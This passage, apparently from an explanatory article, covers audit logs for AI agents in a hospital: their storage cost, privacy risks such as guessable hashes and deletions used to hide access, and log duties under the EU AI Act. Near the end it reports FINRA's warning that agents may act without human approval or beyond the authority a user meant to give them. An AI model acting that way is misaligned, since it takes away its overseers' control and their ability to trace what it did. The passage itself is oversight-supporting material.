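Storing a year of records of actions and authority would cost about $3 a month at two cents per gigabyte per month, and storing a year of complete prompts would cost about $245 a month. Compression would reduce both costs. Sharif estimates that it shrinks old logs to between a fifth and a tenth of their size. Signing the day's 200,000 entries would take less than seven minutes of computing time, at about 2 milliseconds per entry.

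### What it costs in privacy

If the log included the text of every document, the hospital would make 58 million extra copies of patient documents a year. The chart system controls who may open the originals, but the copies would be in a logging system whose users are mostly security staff and software engineers. An engineer investigating why an agent is slow could read psychiatric notes without opening a chart. Anyone who stole the log would get a searchable collection of medical records, sorted by task.

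Both Internet-Drafts deal with this by storing hashes in place of the data. Sharif's draft prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log and states that its hashes can't be reversed. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, but someone can guess a short, predictable request. If a request consists only of a patient number and a document type, a million patients and 50 types give 50 million possible requests. An ordinary computer can hash them all in about a minute and look for a match. The hospital can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash and giving the key only to its auditors.

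A log can compromise a patient's privacy even if it contains no patient data. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that a number shared across services lets each service follow the same user's activity, and that an entry in an outside log shows that an interaction took place even if its content is hidden. For a psychiatric clinic, the name of the service and the time may be enough to embarrass a patient. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different number and keeping the list that links the numbers at the hospital.

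People may also have a right to have their data deleted, which conflicts with a log that nobody is supposed to change. Sharif proposes emptying the entry but keeping its original hash, so that the rest of the chain can still be verified. The emptied entry records when and why the deletion happened, but not who requested or approved it. An employee who wanted to hide the access to chart 412 could erase the record of it and call that a privacy deletion. A hospital using this method would need to add both names and require a second person's approval.

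Any prompts and traces that a hospital keeps should have their own access log, a short retention period and a rule that reviewers open them only for a named investigation. Keeping them for ninety days might be enough to handle most complaints about an insurance request. The hospital can keep the record of actions and authority for years, because it contains much less information that could hurt a patient.

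### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has three main provisions on logs, all limited to systems it classes as high-risk:

- Article 12 requires that a system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
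- Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital or bank that uses the system, to do the same with the logs under its own control. It must also monitor the system and assign people to oversee it.

None of these duties applies yet. The postponement moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Sharif's draft is dated three weeks after the postponement took effect but still gives August 2026 as the start date.

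The Act gives a detailed list of log fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Sharif's compliance checklist presents those fields as if they applied to every high-risk system. Surapani and colleagues more carefully point out that the Act requires traceability but doesn't prescribe how to build it.

Dr. Lee's agent might not be covered even in an EU hospital, because assembling paperwork for someone else's decision is not obviously one of the listed uses. Even for a listed use, the Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or preparatory work, as long as they don't materially influence the decision or build a profile of a person. An agent that decides for a public insurer whether a patient qualifies for treatment is much more likely to count as high-risk.

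For covered systems, the phrase "under its control" could leave a gap. The agent's supplier may hold the records of the model's version and tool calls, while the hospital holds the doctor's order and the chart log. Both could comply with the six-month rule without either having a complete record. A hospital should settle in its contract who keeps which records, and for how long. Six months is also a short time to keep them. The misuse at Memorial Healthcare System went unnoticed for a year, so a six-month log would have lost half the evidence.

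In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, warned that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them, and that the outcomes of tasks with many steps can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, how to monitor their access to systems and data, and where to involve a person. For generative AI in general, the report mentions storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model a firm used and when. The report doesn't create new obligations, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply whether an employee or an agent does the work.
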